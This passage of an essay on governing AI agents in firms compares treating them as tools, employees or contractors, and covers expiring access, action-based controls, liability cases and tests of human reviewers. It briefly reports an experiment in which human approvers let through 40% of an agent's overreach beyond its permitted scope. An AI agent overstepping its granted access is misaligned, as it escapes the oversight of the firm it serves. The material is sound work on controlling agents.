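Firms don't always manage human contractors this well. *AI Governance Contractor Access Control*, published by the access software company hoop.dev, describes older systems that give contractors blanket permissions and leave their access open for days after a project ends. It gives no figures, and hoop.dev has a product to sell, so this shows only that the problem is plausible. US federal guidance asks agencies to make someone responsible for each contractor's exit, which suggests that exits aren't reliably handled otherwise.

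The inspection in step 5 is likely to catch common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the sponsor checks a random sample of 60 invoices from the batch of 3,000. If the agent got 150 of the 3,000 wrong (5%), the sample will include at least one mistake about 95% of the time. But if only three are wrong, and each is a large fraud, the sample will include at least one only about 6% of the time. The sponsor would have to check about 1,900 invoices to raise that chance to 95%. A final inspection therefore can't replace limits on what the agent can do during the job.

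The end date also needs adapting for agents. A human contractor might take until 31 March to finish the invoices, but an agent might finish in a day and keep its access for weeks. The account should close when the sponsor accepts the work or on the end date, whichever comes first.

Critics can object that these controls work on human contractors because contractors want to get paid, keep their reputation and stay out of court. An agent has no such interests. Its supplier does, but a firm that builds its own agent has no supplier to hold to account, and the sponsor is effectively inspecting the firm's own work.

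This objection doesn't apply to most of the controls used on contractors. An expired account stops an agent whether or not it cares about its reputation, and a sponsor can reject a bad batch of work no matter who produced it. Only the controls that depend on motive, such as withholding payment, need a supplier. The objection is stronger against treating agents as employees, because reviews, promotion and discipline all depend on the worker wanting something.

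Outsourcing can also leave a firm unable to judge the work. Spinellis describes how Boeing gave suppliers responsibility for major sections of its 787 aircraft, which made it harder for Boeing to see and fix problems. The programme finished nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget. A sponsor who has forgotten how to reconcile an account can't properly inspect an agent's reconciliation. The contractor model therefore suits a firm that keeps people who could do the job themselves.

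The contractor model suits continuing work less well. An agent that handles the shared invoice inbox all year has no natural end date, so the firm would have to keep renewing its contract. With 90-day terms, 200 agents would need about 800 renewals a year, and busy sponsors might approve them without reviewing them.

### Calling an agent a contractor doesn't move the blame

Whether a human worker is an employee or an independent contractor can decide who pays for an accident. Under the common law, which courts develop through their rulings, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. A client is generally not liable for a contractor's wrongs, with exceptions such as some kinds of dangerous work.

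Courts look at the actual relationship as well as the name on the contract. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the US Supreme Court focused on the hiring party's right to control how the work is done. It also listed factors such as the skill involved, who supplies the tools, how long the relationship lasts and how the worker is paid, and said that no single factor is decisive.

A firm can't use this rule to escape liability by calling its agent a contractor, because the rule only covers contractors that are people or companies, which could include the software's supplier but not the software itself.

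Air Canada tried a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

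British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, so the case doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent makes a payment or signs a contract.

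The Canadian tribunal and the US appeals court both refused to treat software as a person. The tribunal held the company that deployed the chatbot responsible for it in Moffatt's case, while the appeals court treated the shopper who directed Perplexity's Assistant as the one accessing Amazon. A firm that rules out the software as the responsible party therefore still has to work out whether the user, the owner or the supplier should be responsible.

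### A category of its own

The best argument for a separate category is that agents can do things that neither ordinary tools nor human workers can. For instance, a contractor's badge admits one person, but a firm can copy an agent 50 times in an afternoon.

Copies of an agent can also defeat a basic safeguard against fraud and error. Firms normally give jobs such as trading and recording trades to different people, who are unlikely to make the same mistake or want the same thing. Spinellis recalls that Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after the trader Nick Leeson effectively controlled both. If one copy of an agent schedules payments and another approves them, the two may share the same weaknesses even though they have separate accounts.

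Because an agent works quickly, a small misunderstanding can cause many errors before anyone reviews its work. If a clerk who handles 80 invoices a day misapplies a discount to all of them, a review after 20 working days would find 1,600 errors. An agent that makes the same mistake on 5,000 invoices a day would have made 100,000. A firm that reviews the agent monthly, as it does its staff, would be using a schedule suited to human speed.

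Months of good results are also weaker evidence of how an agent will behave once its supplier updates the model. A contracting firm can send a different person halfway through a job, but the client would usually notice. A sensible rule would be to repeat the original tests after each update before restoring the agent's full access.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) proposes a separate identity type for agents. Bradshaw argues that a human identity doesn't fit because an agent can't complete ethics training or face discipline, and that a service identity doesn't fit because it assumes the program behaves predictably. Under the proposal, each agent would have a named business sponsor, a written mandate, narrow permissions that expire, and a cap on how many copies run at once. The firm would also declare whether the agent works alone, on someone's behalf or under supervision,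 and keep records that let an investigator reconstruct its decisions.

Sceptics can point out that little of this is new. The sponsor and the expiry date come from how firms treat contractors, and short-lived credentials come from workload identity. NIST also regards most problems with agents' access as old. Bradshaw concedes that the label on the account matters less than the controls attached to it.

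A separate category could still help in practice. The staff forms that some US agencies adapted for software robots had no space to name the person who looked after the robot. A form made for agents could have spaces for the sponsor, the model version and the maximum number of copies. An administrator who had to fill in those spaces would be less likely to forget these details. But the new category won't solve this problem if the firm lets people leave the spaces blank.

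### Controls based on actions and consequences

Other writers would set controls for each action, whatever the firm calls the agent. In *Practical Zero-Trust Controls for Production AI Agents*, Trent (2026) recommends human approval, or at least a prominent notification, whenever an agent changes something outside its own workspace, such as by sending an email or altering a cloud system. Trent allows looser rules for read-only tools. Reading and sending mail are also separate permissions, so an agent that needs to read messages can't automatically send them.

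Spinellis would let agents do work that is bounded, observable, reversible and easy to check, but would not give them the final say on safety-critical decisions, employment and legal judgements or irreversible payments. The table applies these ideas to an invoice agent, using hypothetical limits.

| Action | Possible harm | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read a listed invoice | Small | Allow and log |
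| Draft a memo on a mismatch | Small if someone reads it first | Allow; the user checks it before relying on it |
| Email a known supplier | Embarrassment or a leak | Allow standard requests; a person approves anything else |
| Schedule £300 to a known supplier | Limited, and the firm can cancel before the payment run | Allow up to a daily total; check a sample |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Large, and hard to reverse | A person phones the supplier, and a second person approves |
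| Read the payroll | Loss of privacy | Block, because the task doesn't need it |

The same rules apply whether the firm calls the agent a tool or a colleague. They also focus human review on a few important decisions. If the agent takes 1,000 steps a day and 20 of them could cause serious harm, a person reviews 20 requests instead of 1,000.

European law takes a broadly similar approach. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act has no legal category called "agent". An agent's duties depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. An agent that processes invoices has to comply with data protection law if it handles personal data. If the same agent also assessed creditworthiness, it could become a high-risk system with many more duties. An agent that ranks job applicants is also high-risk.

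Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced can't currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

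Sorting actions by risk is difficult, however. Even reading can be risky, because an agent that reads staff calendars and medical invoices could work out who is ill. Darapaneni and colleagues allow for this by treating what an agent may infer as a separate permission from what data it may open. Small actions can also add up. A £300 per-payment limit does little good if the agent can schedule 500 payments, so the table includes a daily total.

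Human approval is also fallible. In Yan's experiment, people who approved or refused every step still let through 40% of an agent's overreach. Controls on individual actions work best when the software blocks the most dangerous steps outright and people review only the few requests that need judgement.

This approach also leaves open who should draw up the table, respond when something goes wrong or notice that the agent's job has changed. A firm still needs a sponsor, as in the contractor view, or a manager, as in the employee view, to do these things.

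### Owners, review standards and escalation

Kropp and colleagues, who ran the experiment with managers, offer advice that a firm could follow under any of these views. They recommend a named human owner for each agent, minimum standards for review, and escalation that doesn't replace checking. They describe the wider aim as integrating AI in ways that preserve accountability and maintain quality.

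The experiment's evidence is strongest for minimum review standards, because it doesn't depend on what the agent is called. Managers missed more than half of the errors on average even when they thought a tool had written the documents. A standard for invoices might require the reviewer to compare the bank details with the supplier's record, add up the total again and open the original order for any large payment. The experiment shows why a firm might need such a standard, but it didn't test whether one would help.

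The evidence for naming an owner is less direct. Managers at firms with agents on their organization charts assigned less responsibility to themselves when they read about an AI employee, though this result was statistically weak. The experiment did not test whether naming an owner would solve the problem. Better support comes from the neglected service accounts and from Barings. Spinellis notes that unclear reporting lines at the bank left nobody clearly responsible for supervising Leeson.

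The advice on escalation applies to the same small subgroup, whose managers caught fewer errors but asked for a second review more often. A firm could require the first reviewer to record what they checked before passing a document on. This takes little effort, and the second reviewer would know where to look.

A firm can test its own reviewers as the researchers did, by planting known errors in a few of its agent's drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find four out of ten, the firm has a problem with its checking, whether it calls the agent a tool, an employee or a contractor.
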